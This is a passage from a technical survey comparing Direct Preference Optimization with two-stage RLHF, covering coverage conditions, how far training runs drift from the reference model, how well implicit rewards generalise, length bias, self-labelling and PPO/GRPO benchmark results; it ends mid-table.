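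Song and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that DPO can't guarantee any performance on the KL-penalised objective without *global coverage*. This condition requires a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every policy and response, with training responses drawn from the reference model. IPO doesn't escape, because its loss is equally blind to $y_3$. An appendix by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues gives a three-response example of their own in which infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss, and restricts their uniqueness theorem to data that cover everything the reference model can produce. Reward distillation on the same pairs would have the same gap.

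A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite, but it could still be large. If the reference probability of $y_3$ were $e^{-50}$, which is ordinary for a long text, the policy that answers $y_3$ 99% of the time would have a KL of about 49 nats. DPO's loss would not reflect this shift. Two-stage RLHF at $\beta=0.1$ would subtract 4.9 from the policy's reward, so it would make the shift only if the reward model overrated $y_3$ by about 5.

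RLHF therefore needs only *local coverage*, a weaker condition that applies the bound just to policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. RLHF's KL penalty keeps the policy in that region. The guarantee is useful only if $C$ is reasonably small there, and Song and colleagues warn that $C$ can be very large even when the KL divergence is bounded.

Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) is a compromise. It trains on the recorded pairs with the DPO loss, and also samples new responses from the policy to estimate and penalise the KL divergence. The new responses don't need labels or a reward model, but generating them takes extra time. On the Reddit summaries, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge, and a lower KL divergence. It also did better than DPO on general chat benchmarks after training on UltraFeedback.

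### How far real training runs go

DPO starts at the reference model and takes a limited number of steps. For a pair with unanimous labels, the gradient of the loss with respect to the implicit reward gap $g$ shrinks as $g$ grows. If the network responds equally strongly to each step, the training time needed to reach a gap of $g$ is proportional to $g+e^g-1$. A gap of 5 takes 56 times as long as a gap of 1, and a gap of 10 about 8,000 times as long. No practical run gets close to the infinite gap that would minimize the loss, but a small gap can still be a large change from the reference model. At $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 1 means that the log-probability ratio between the two responses has shifted by 10 nats from its value under the reference model.

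Most runs also pass over the data only once or a few times, and the model uses the same weights for every prompt. A single pass gives the model little chance to memorise a pair's label, so it mostly learns patterns shared across many pairs, and the labels on those pairs do disagree.

Some direct methods work without a reference model. SimPO, which compares the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, can match DPO. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) takes this as a sign that offline training doesn't need a reference model while it stays within a safe KL range. On this account, a short run stays close to the starting model mainly because it is short. The paper also warns that larger margins make over-optimisation worse, and that methods without a reference model need other safeguards.

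*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) shows that DPO's results depend heavily on the length of training and the learning rate. The researchers first trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on texts about 265 stories and articles, then used DPO to help it answer questions about them from memory. The preferred responses were correct answers, and the rejected ones were the model's own. Before DPO, the model answered 56.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly. The table shows results for ordinary DPO at three learning rates, all with $\beta=0.1$ and one pass over the data.

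| Learning rate | Best accuracy during training | Final accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{-6}$ | 52.8% | 47.0% | 5.8 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 56.0% | 54.6% | 1.4 |
| $2.5\times10^{-7}$ | 56.5% | 56.3% | 0.3 |

Yamamoto and Kawahara explain the drop as overshoot. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ has to do at least as well on the RLHF objective as the reference model, whose KL penalty is zero, so

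$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the gain in average reward. If the gain is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the ideal policy moves at most 10 nats. This bound doesn't apply to the trained policy, which can pass the ideal one and keep going.

The evidence for overshoot here is the fall in accuracy, not a measured KL divergence. About two thirds of the rejected responses were factually correct, so DPO was suppressing right answers from the start. In the runs on unfiltered data, between 16% and 41% of the answers no longer followed the required format, which accounts for part of the fall in accuracy. But neither problem explains why accuracy fell much less at a lower learning rate with the same data and the same $\beta$. IPO has a finite target, but its accuracy also fell sharply late in training at the highest learning rate.

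They describe early stopping, a lower learning rate and filtering the data as interchangeable, since each reduces the total change to the weights. Their results support this only in part. One filter, which kept about a tenth of the pairs, cut the drop in accuracy at the highest learning rate to 0.5 points. Another, which kept a third, left a drop of 6.5 points, slightly more than with no filter. The gentlest setting in the table left accuracy where it had been before DPO, so staying close to the reference model was not enough to improve it. Their own method, which reverses the preference when the rejected answer is correct, reached 59.2% at the middle learning rate.

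New data can correct a policy in ways that a short training run can't. If the policy drifts towards a response missing from the original dataset, annotators will start to see that response in fresh samples, and their labels can make it less likely again. This requires recent samples. In the refusal experiment, the model generated both responses in every pair, but Razin and colleagues collected them before training began. Most pairs compared two refusals, so they didn't compare refusals with the harmful answers that the model gave later.

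## How well does the implicit reward judge new responses?

Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, even if training has made the policy worse. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) describes this as an advantage because the implicit reward stays aligned with its policy throughout training, whereas explicit reward models perform worse when the data change. Researchers measure how often the implicit reward also scores the better of two answers higher by comparing its rankings with the labels on held-out pairs, which the model did not see in training.

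The usual measure is reward accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 50%, and noisy labels keep even the true reward below 100%. Comparing two scoring methods on the same pairs is therefore more useful than comparing accuracies across datasets.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit reward models and DPO models from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The three training sets were Anthropic's dialogue dataset, UltraFeedback, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own training set and on five other datasets, which included summaries and answers to questions from Reddit. The table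 averages their results over the three models.

| Training set | Same dataset: implicit | Same dataset: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Anthropic dialogues | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |
| Average | 76.7% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 66.3% |

On familiar data, neither kind of reward has an overall advantage. On the other datasets, the explicit reward model had the higher average accuracy for all nine combinations of model and training set, by 1.0 to 4.9 points. Lin and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and number of passes separately for each method, and for the best $\beta$ for DPO, so poor tuning of DPO is not an obvious explanation. However, they searched only on UltraFeedback and used the same settings everywhere else.

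Changing the dataset affected scores more than the choice of reward did. Scores on the other datasets were about 10 points lower for the explicit models and about 13 points lower for the implicit rewards, although noisier labels in those datasets could account for part of both drops. The explicit model's advantage was less consistent on individual test sets than in the averages. With Gemma 2B, the implicit reward was slightly ahead in 4 of the 15 combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set. For example, after training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward scored 68.8% on Nectar, another chat dataset, while the explicit model scored 67.8%. After training on Anthropic's dialogues, however, the implicit reward scored 64.0% on Nectar and the explicit model scored 68.9%.

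New datasets usually differ in both their prompts and their responses, so Lin and colleagues also used Gemma 2B to test each change separately. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles labelled by the same group of annotators. To change the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but used two versions of Llama 3 8B to generate new responses, which GPT-4 labelled. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward model in both tests.

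They also ran the Gemma 2B models on RewardBench, a widely used collection of test pairs about chat, safety and reasoning. The explicit model averaged 69.4% and the implicit reward 63.8% after training on UltraFeedback, and 68.5% and 61.6% after training on the Anthropic dialogues. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward scored higher, with 60.1% against 56.3%.

A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), tests whether reward models can follow diverse preferences. The implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B, a DPO-trained model built on Llama 3.1, chose the right response in 55.4% of pairs, not far above chance. Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit reward model also built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 68.0%. When the task was to pick the best of several responses, Tülu scored 31.1% and Skywork scored 46.6%. The two released models had different training data, so the difference in accuracy doesn't isolate the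 effect of using an implicit reward. Still, the results show that a good chat model's log-ratio can't be assumed to judge responses as well as a dedicated reward model.

### How one training pair changes other scores

An explicit reward model and an implicit reward can start from the same network and use the same data and loss. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked why the two still generalise differently. They calculated how a training step on one preference pair changes the score of another response.

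An explicit reward model scores a response with an inner product, $r=\langle u,h\rangle$, where $u$ is a learned vector and $h$ is the hidden representation, a vector that summarises the text up to the end of the response. An implicit reward depends on the token probabilities, which the model computes from the hidden representation at every position and each token's vector. To simplify the calculation, Razin and colleagues assume that training leaves the representations fixed and changes only $u$ in the explicit model and the token vectors in the implicit one.

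Take a training pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, and let $z$ be another response, possibly to another prompt. In the explicit model, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the score of $z$ by

$$\Delta r(z)=\eta\, g\,\big\langle h_z,\;h_{y_w}-h_{y_l}\big\rangle$$

where $g=\sigma(r_l-r_w)$ is the weight of the pair in the loss. The score of $z$ rises if its representation is closer to the winner's than to the loser's, in the sense of having a larger inner product with it. The words in $z$ matter only through their effect on the representation. Since representations encode much of a text's meaning, a response can gain from a training example with which it shares no words.

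The change in the implicit reward is a sum over pairs of positions, $i$ in $z$ and $j$ in a training response:

$$\Delta \hat r(z)\approx\eta\, g\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}(y_w)\,\langle h_{z,i},h_{w,j}\rangle-\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}(y_l)\,\langle h_{z,i},h_{l,j}\rangle\Big]$$

Here $h_{z,i}$ is the representation just before token $i$ of $z$, and $h_{w,j}$ and $h_{l,j}$ are the corresponding vectors for the winner and the loser. The similarity of the representations still matters, but each term now has a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. For a training response $y$, it is

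$$\rho_{ij}(y)=\mathbb{1}[z_i=y_j]-p_j(z_i)-q_i(y_j)+\sum_v q_i(v)\,p_j(v)$$

where $q_i$ and $p_j$ are the model's next-token probabilities at the two positions. If the tokens match, the coefficient is positive and the term works as in the explicit model. If they differ, the coefficient can be negative, and it is most likely to be negative when each token would have been a natural choice in the other's place. Synonyms are a typical case. The more similar the contexts are, the more the synonym then loses.

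Suppose a prompt has four possible one-token answers. "Yes" and "Sure" each have probability 0.4, and "No" and "Never" each have probability 0.1. The training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". All four answers follow the same text, so the inner products in the implicit formula are equal, and we can set them to 1. The coefficient for "Sure" is $-0.4-0.4+0.34=-0.46$ with "Yes" and $-0.4-0.1+0.34=-0.16$ with "No", so the implicit reward of "Sure" changes by $-0.46+0.16=-0.30$.

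For the explicit model, suppose the representation after each answer is (1, 1) for "Yes", (1, 0.8) for "Sure", (1, −1) for "No" and (1, −0.8) for "Never". The table leaves out factors common to all entries in a column.

| Answer | Change in implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (preferred in training) | +0.7 | +2.0 |
| Sure | −0.3 | +1.6 |
| No (rejected in training) | −1.3 | −2.0 |
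| Never | −0.3 | −1.6 |

After training on one pair, the explicit model scores "Sure" higher than "Never". The implicit reward lowers both scores by the same amount, so they are still tied.

Razin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this tie persists throughout training. Besides fixed representations, the theorem assumes that every training response is a single token, that both models can rank all the training pairs correctly, and that the learning rate is small. The test pairs consist of single tokens that never occurred as responses in training. Both models then fit the training set perfectly, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50%. This happens because the loss on a one-token pair depends only on the vectors of its two tokens, so training never changes the vectors of the test tokens.

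The explicit model doesn't have this limitation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it succeeds. Its vector $u$ gradually turns towards the direction that separates the winners' representations from the losers' by the widest margin. After enough training, the model correctly ranks every test pair that this direction ranks correctly, which could be anywhere from none to all of them.

The assumption of fixed representations is strong. In the likelihood-displacement experiments, training could also change the representations. Teaching Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" made other spellings of "yes" more likely. Without the assumption, the formula has extra terms that depend on the network's architecture. Razin and colleagues trained all the weights in their experiments, and they argue from the results that these terms don't cancel the effect.

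### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

In the first of these experiments, prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed, which were always preferred, and four that disagreed. They trained explicit and implicit versions of four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, then replaced the responses with paraphrases.

Both versions had perfect accuracy with the original responses, even on new prompts. With the paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right in only 2.2% of pairs on the training prompts and 1.9% on new ones. These accuracies are far below 50%, so the implicit reward usually scored paraphrased disagreement higher than paraphrased agreement. The negative coefficients for synonyms can explain this reversal, but the theorem can't, because it predicts ties. However, the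 training data had only eight distinct responses, so a model can fit the labels from a few words, which is far harder with thousands of varied responses.

The main comparison used ordinary preference data and six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one set of runs, Razin and colleagues trained the models on UltraFeedback. To change the wording but not the content, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. To change the subject, they tested on mathematics and code. In a second set of runs, they trained the models on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions. They then used the mathematics pairs in RewardBench to test new wording, and chat and code to test new subjects.

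| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematics runs fit the explanation well. When the problems come from another source, the implicit reward's accuracy falls from near-perfect to chance, while the explicit model's accuracy does not drop.

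The chat runs fit this explanation less well. If wording were the main difficulty, paraphrasing and translation should widen the gap between the two kinds of reward, but they shrink it from 10.6 points to 6.3. Both kinds of reward lose roughly a third of their advantage over guessing. Razin and colleagues reply that responses in the ordinary test set are already similar to the training responses in meaning but worded differently. That could explain why there is a gap on the ordinary test set, but not why paraphrasing and translation shrink it.

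It is also unclear why the gap on the ordinary UltraFeedback test set is so large here, when Lin and colleagues found a gap of less than 2 points with other models and training settings. The size of the explicit model's advantage probably depends a lot on how each model is trained.

After training on UltraFeedback, implicit rewards scored about 10 points higher than explicit ones on new subjects. After training on RewardMATH the two were about equal, but only because both scored close to chance. The earlier RewardBench results were mixed. In the reasoning category, which also covers mathematics and code, Gemma 2B trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0% as an explicit model and 71.7% as an implicit one. Trained on Chatbot Arena, it scored 62.0% as an explicit model and 73.6% as an implicit one. Razin and colleagues leave open what would make an implicit reward better at judging unfamiliar subjects.

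They also tested two simpler explanations for the implicit reward's lower accuracy and found support for neither. The implicit reward uses the representations at every token, including those in the middle of a response, where the meaning is still incomplete, but training explicit models on all of these representations didn't reproduce the gap. It also subtracts the reference model's log-probability, but leaving the reference model out didn't remove the gap.

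None of the models that Lin or Razin and their colleagues trained had more than 8 billion parameters. Larger models might have representations that help the explicit reward more, or they might learn enough from pretraining to depend less on particular words, so extrapolating from these results would be risky.

### Judging an answer without being able to produce it

Another explanation is that, with an implicit reward, the same network has to both generate responses and score them. For many problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, so a network that has to learn both might be worse at checking than an explicit reward model, which only has to check.

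Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward can have perfect accuracy even if its policy almost never produces a correct answer. Suppose the true reward is $\delta$ for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The formula for the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by $\exp(\delta/\beta)$ and then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. The implicit reward of every correct answer is then $\delta$ higher than that of every incorrect one, so its accuracy is 100%. But the total probability of a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. With $\delta=\beta=1$, a reference model that succeeds once in a billion attempts becomes a policy that succeeds fewer than three times in a billion.

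Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every network. Each prompt described a network with at least one such cycle. Both responses listed the network's points in some order, but only the preferred one was a valid cycle. They trained Pythia 1B both ways.

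The implicit reward was higher for the valid cycle in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. Yet the same policy didn't generate a correct cycle for any network in the training or test set. So a policy doesn't have to learn to solve a problem before its implicit reward can distinguish valid solutions from invalid ones, though the difficulty of generating answers may affect the quality of the policy's own responses.

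This test is also easy in a way that fits the wording explanation, because the model never has to score an answer made of unfamiliar tokens. In both training and testing, winners and losers use the same small set of labels in different orders.

### A preference for long answers

The implicit reward of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the gap between two responses of different lengths partly reflects length, as *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, points out. The direction of the effect depends on the source of the responses. The policy's own responses have a positive implicit reward on average. If that reward is spread evenly over the tokens, longer responses score higher whatever their quality. With an average log-ratio of 0.05 nats per token, a 300-token response totals 15 nats and a 100-token response totals 5. At $\beta=0.1$, the longer response's reward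 is 1 higher, which would correspond to 73% of annotators preferring it. Responses from the reference model have a negative implicit reward on average, so longer ones tend to score lower.

This could explain a result from a 2024 study of length in DPO by Park and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues cite. The implicit reward was only weakly correlated with length on preference data like those used in training, but the correlation was substantial on responses sampled from the trained policy. In 11 of 12 settings where the training objective included a length penalty, length still explained between 19% and 37% of the variation in implicit rewards on the policy's own responses. A test on held-out pairs from the training set can therefore miss a bias that appears when the implicit reward is used to score new output.

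*Limite 1B* replaces the sum with the average log-ratio per token and states that this removes the bias. This works if every token contributes about equally, but it can fail when the log-ratio is concentrated in part of the response. For example, adding 100 tokens with log-ratios of zero to a 100-token response leaves the sum unchanged but halves the average. The identity behind the implicit reward also no longer holds with averaging, because the policy is optimal for the sum, not the average.

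A correction for length should not remove every advantage of longer answers, since some are better because they contain more. Lamparth and colleagues cite work on explicit reward models in which two methods of weakening the link between reward and length also lowered overall accuracy. Both methods more than doubled the error rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response.

### Using the score to label new training data

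Despite these weaknesses, the implicit reward can be good enough to improve the model it came from. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with Zephyr 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B, both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they sampled 16 responses from the current model and scored them with its implicit reward. They then made a new preference pair, with the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. They ran DPO on the new pairs, using the current model as the reference model, and repeated the process once.

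The raw scores strongly favored long answers. Winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty proportional to response length, and chose its size so that winners and losers had nearly the same average length. With the penalty, winners were on average 21 characters shorter than losers. They also mixed the new pairs with pairs from the original dataset, to guard against the model forgetting what it had learned from the original pairs.

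AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After two rounds, the length-corrected win rate rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr and from 18.2% to 27.6% for Llama. Continuing DPO on the original pairs for the same time raised Llama only to 21.0% and lowered Zephyr to 5.0%. Asking the model to grade its own answers in words also worked less well than using the implicit reward, reaching 14.1% for Zephyr and 21.8% for Llama.

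The length penalty accounted for much of the gain. The table gives Zephyr's results after one round, with and without the original pairs in the mixture. Zephyr's win rate before that round was 12.7%.

| Length penalty | Win rate, new pairs only | Average length | Win rate, half original pairs | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 2,570 | 15.9% | 2,600 |
| Balanced lengths | 18.9% | 2,109 | 19.0% | 1,848 |
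| Twice as strong | 14.4% | 876 | 14.9% | 1,185 |

Lin and colleagues also used an implicit reward to label new responses, starting from Gemma 2B after DPO, which had a win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. Two rounds with the implicit reward raised it to 11.1%, and two rounds with an explicit reward model raised it to 13.9%. Their procedure had no length penalty, and the small gain from the implicit reward resembles the gain in this table for Zephyr without the penalty. This suggests that an explicit reward model is safer for labelling unless the implicit reward is corrected first.

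Chen and colleagues did find a case where the implicit reward judged responses better than explicit reward models. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses, it agreed with GPT-4o's preferences 69.8% of the time. An explicit reward model with the same starting model and training data agreed 62.4% of the time, and another, trained on 555,000 preference pairs, agreed 65.6% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the lead over the second model could be due to chance.

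The comparison also favors the implicit reward. The 500 pairs came from the self-training dataset, so each consisted of the responses with the highest and lowest length-corrected implicit reward out of 16. A judge is usually more reliable when its scores for two responses are far apart, and these pairs had the largest gap in implicit reward for each prompt. The 69.8% is a fair estimate of the new labels' accuracy, but it is probably higher than the implicit reward's accuracy on two randomly chosen responses.

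It may seem odd that a policy can learn anything from its own implicit reward, for which it is already optimal. The answer is that the second round changes the reference model. If $\pi_1$ is the policy after the first round, then $\pi_1=\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta)$. An ideal second round with the same $\beta$ and the same reward, but with $\pi_1$ as the reference model, gives

$$\pi_2\;\propto\;\pi_1\exp(\hat r/\beta)=\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(2\hat r/\beta)$$

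This is the policy that the first round would have produced with half the $\beta$. In the three-response example, the second round would move the optimum at $\beta=1$ to the optimum at $\beta=0.5$ and raise the probability of the best response from 0.53 to 0.80. The second round adds no information about which answers people prefer. It moves the policy further in the same direction, so it also amplifies the mistakes in the implicit reward. Chen and colleagues' procedure differs from this ideal because it applies a length penalty, includes the original pairs and uses labels that record only the extremes. The calculation may still help explain why they found no further improvement after three rounds.

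A length penalty can have side effects that a win rate doesn't measure. Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this with reinforcement learning on an explicit reward, so their experiment isn't direct evidence about DPO. But their penalty had the same form as the one Chen and colleagues used. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with penalties of different strengths. As the penalty increased, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence.

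They call this *reward bias substitution*, where a correction removes one bias from the reward and training then exploits another. They also prove that no measurement on a fixed set of responses can rule it out, even if the true reward of every response is known. For the proof, they construct four cases that have the same rewards on the test data, both before and after the correction, and differ only in the reference model. The correction improves the optimal policy in two of the cases and makes it worse in the other two. They extend the result to corrections applied to DPO's implicit reward, so even knowing its exact accuracy on held-out pairs would not show whether such a correction had worked. Checking whether it worked requires sampling responses from the policy trained on the corrected reward and measuring their quality along with other traits such as confidence and flattery.

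## Do the two methods produce equally good models in practice?

In most controlled comparisons, two-stage RLHF has produced a better model than DPO on a fixed dataset, though sometimes by less than a point. In the most direct recent comparison, the gap mostly disappeared when DPO also trained on fresh responses from the current policy.

The methods differ in several ways at once, which makes comparisons hard to interpret. Two-stage RLHF trains an explicit reward model and uses it to score responses that the policy generates during training, so it is an *online* method. It has usually optimised the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the token probabilities. DPO has a different loss and no explicit reward model, and is normally *offline*, meaning it learns from responses collected before training.

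### PPO against DPO in 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared the methods on dialogue and programming. They trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue dataset and asked GPT-4 to compare the answers. It preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and rated the rest as ties. They also tried *iterative DPO*, which samples new responses, labels them with an explicit reward model, runs DPO on them and repeats. PPO beat this version by 36% to 28%.

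On a dataset about safety and helpfulness, DPO's results depended heavily on how well the data matched the starting model. The final model answered safely 55.4% of the time when the starting model had been trained only on general instructions, and 71.8% when it had first been trained to imitate safe responses from the preference dataset. Four rounds of iterative DPO raised the latter figure to 99.9%. PPO reached 99.5% without the imitation step. It also scored much higher on helpfulness, which iterative DPO did not improve.

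For programming, they used Code Llama 34B and used test cases to check whether each program was correct. The table shows the share of problems in the APPS dataset that each model solved with at least one of five programs. The PPO rows add one change at a time.

| | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
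| PPO, basic version | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + rescaled advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

The basic version of PPO performed far worse than iterative DPO, so a study that tested only that version would have reached the opposite conclusion. The last change also loosens the KL constraint. The reference model now follows the policy, so the penalty no longer measures the policy's distance from the starting model.

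On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, the starting model solved 15.2% of the problems, the PPO model 22.4%, and the ordinary DPO model none. The DPO model often wrote meaningless fragments of code. This result looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of what DPO can learn.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference. They trained Tülu 2 13B with both methods on each of five preference datasets, using the same labelled pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model. PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks was higher than DPO's on every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points (mean 0.7). Across the datasets, PPO scored an average of 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It also averaged 2.3 points higher on safety, but almost all of that lead came from one dataset,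 the votes from Chatbot Arena. On three of the other four, PPO was slightly less safe than DPO.

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before DPO. UltraFeedback contains an overall rating of each response and separate ratings for qualities such as honesty. Choosing winners by the average of the separate ratings instead of the overall rating raised the DPO score from 60.3 to 61.0, which is as much as PPO gained over DPO on average.

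Ivison and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with both DPO and PPO. They write that DPO did better, but PPO scored higher in their results, 64.9 to 64.1.

### Fresh responses matter more than the loss

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used IPO for both online and offline training so that the loss was the same. Their policies had 770 million parameters. A preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled the original pairs and judged the results in place of human annotators. Offline training used the labelled pairs directly. Online training first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, then used it to label responses from the current policy.

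Across four datasets, online training generally gave higher win rates than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best win rates were also higher. More tuning can't explain this advantage, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths offline but only one configuration online.

The online policies might have done better because they saw more varied responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the labelled pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. This helped little, except on the Chatbot Arena data. The pairs and labels were the same as in the online run, so their benefit depended on when the policy saw them. Slightly shuffling the pairs did no harm, which suggests the responses have to be recent but don't have to be brand new.

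Better responses did not help either. Offline training on pairs from the final online policy barely improved on the starting model, even though the final policy was much stronger. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. But these results may depend partly on the loss. When Tang and colleagues trained the policy only to imitate the winner of each pair, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training.

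By 2025, researchers were often comparing DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with three kinds of DPO, using each to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In every run, the model wrote its own training responses. An answer checker scored the mathematics responses, and an explicit reward model scored the chat responses.

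The DPO runs differed in how often the researchers updated the model that wrote the responses. Offline DPO used the starting model throughout, while online DPO used the current policy at every step. The table shows the results. GPT-4o judged the two chat tests.

| | MATH500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
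| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO got its rewards from the same source as the other runs, so its lower scores are probably due mainly to outdated responses. Another reason may be that some of the DPO runs updated the reference model along with the copy that wrote the responses, which lets the policy move further in total.

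The choice of loss made much less difference. Online DPO scored higher than GRPO on MATH500 and AlpacaEval 2 but lower on Arena-Hard, and combining the two losses did no better than DPO alone in mathematics. Updating every 100 steps was enough for mathematics, where it gave 58.9%, but it made training on chat unstable.

This is hard to reconcile with the APPS results, where iterative DPO made the model worse. The results may differ because of how the studies handled problems that the model couldn't solve. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped them, while Xu and colleagues used a correct program from the dataset as the winner. The model might almost never have written such a program itself. If so, these pairs would have brought back the mismatch that fresh sampling is meant to avoid.

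Results from 2026 are mixed. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that DPO did slightly better than GRPO at training a model to write plans for another agent, with a success rate of 21% versus 18%. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 variants of DPO under identical conditions and found that the ranking of algorithms can reverse with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO called SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points. Unlike DPO, GRPO normally learns from responses the model generates during training, so this gap may not come from the loss.

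### What the explicit reward model adds

A better explicit reward model doesn't necessarily lead to a much better policy. Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion one. When the reward models picked the best of 16 responses, the larger one improved the starting model's scores by 10.3 points and the smaller one by 5.8. But after PPO training, the policy's average score was only 0.6 points higher with the larger reward model. Most of that gain came from grade-school math problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

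Isolating the effect of an explicit reward model requires keeping the sampling the same and changing only the source of the labels. Lin and colleagues came close to this in the labelling experiment described earlier. Labels from an explicit reward model improved the policy more than labels from the implicit reward did, so the explicit model seems to retain some advantage when both methods use fresh responses, although a length correction might have reduced it.

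In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues ask why an explicit reward model should help. Like Shi and colleagues, they prove that two-stage RLHF and direct training have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards. Their proof assumes perfect optimisation. When there is a reference model, it also assumes that the policy class contains the best unrestricted policy.

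The theorem makes the advantage of online training puzzling. The explicit reward model learns only from the preference pairs, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do. Sampling from the policy adds no human judgements either.

Swamy and colleagues nevertheless found a clear gap between online and offline DPO when they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same model and preference data and used the same DPO loss. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with an explicit reward model, and paired the best with the worst. Online DPO had a win rate about 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO, as judged by GPT-4o. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and extra training steps did not explain its advantage.

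They tested or argued against five explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it as the whole explanation |
|---|---|
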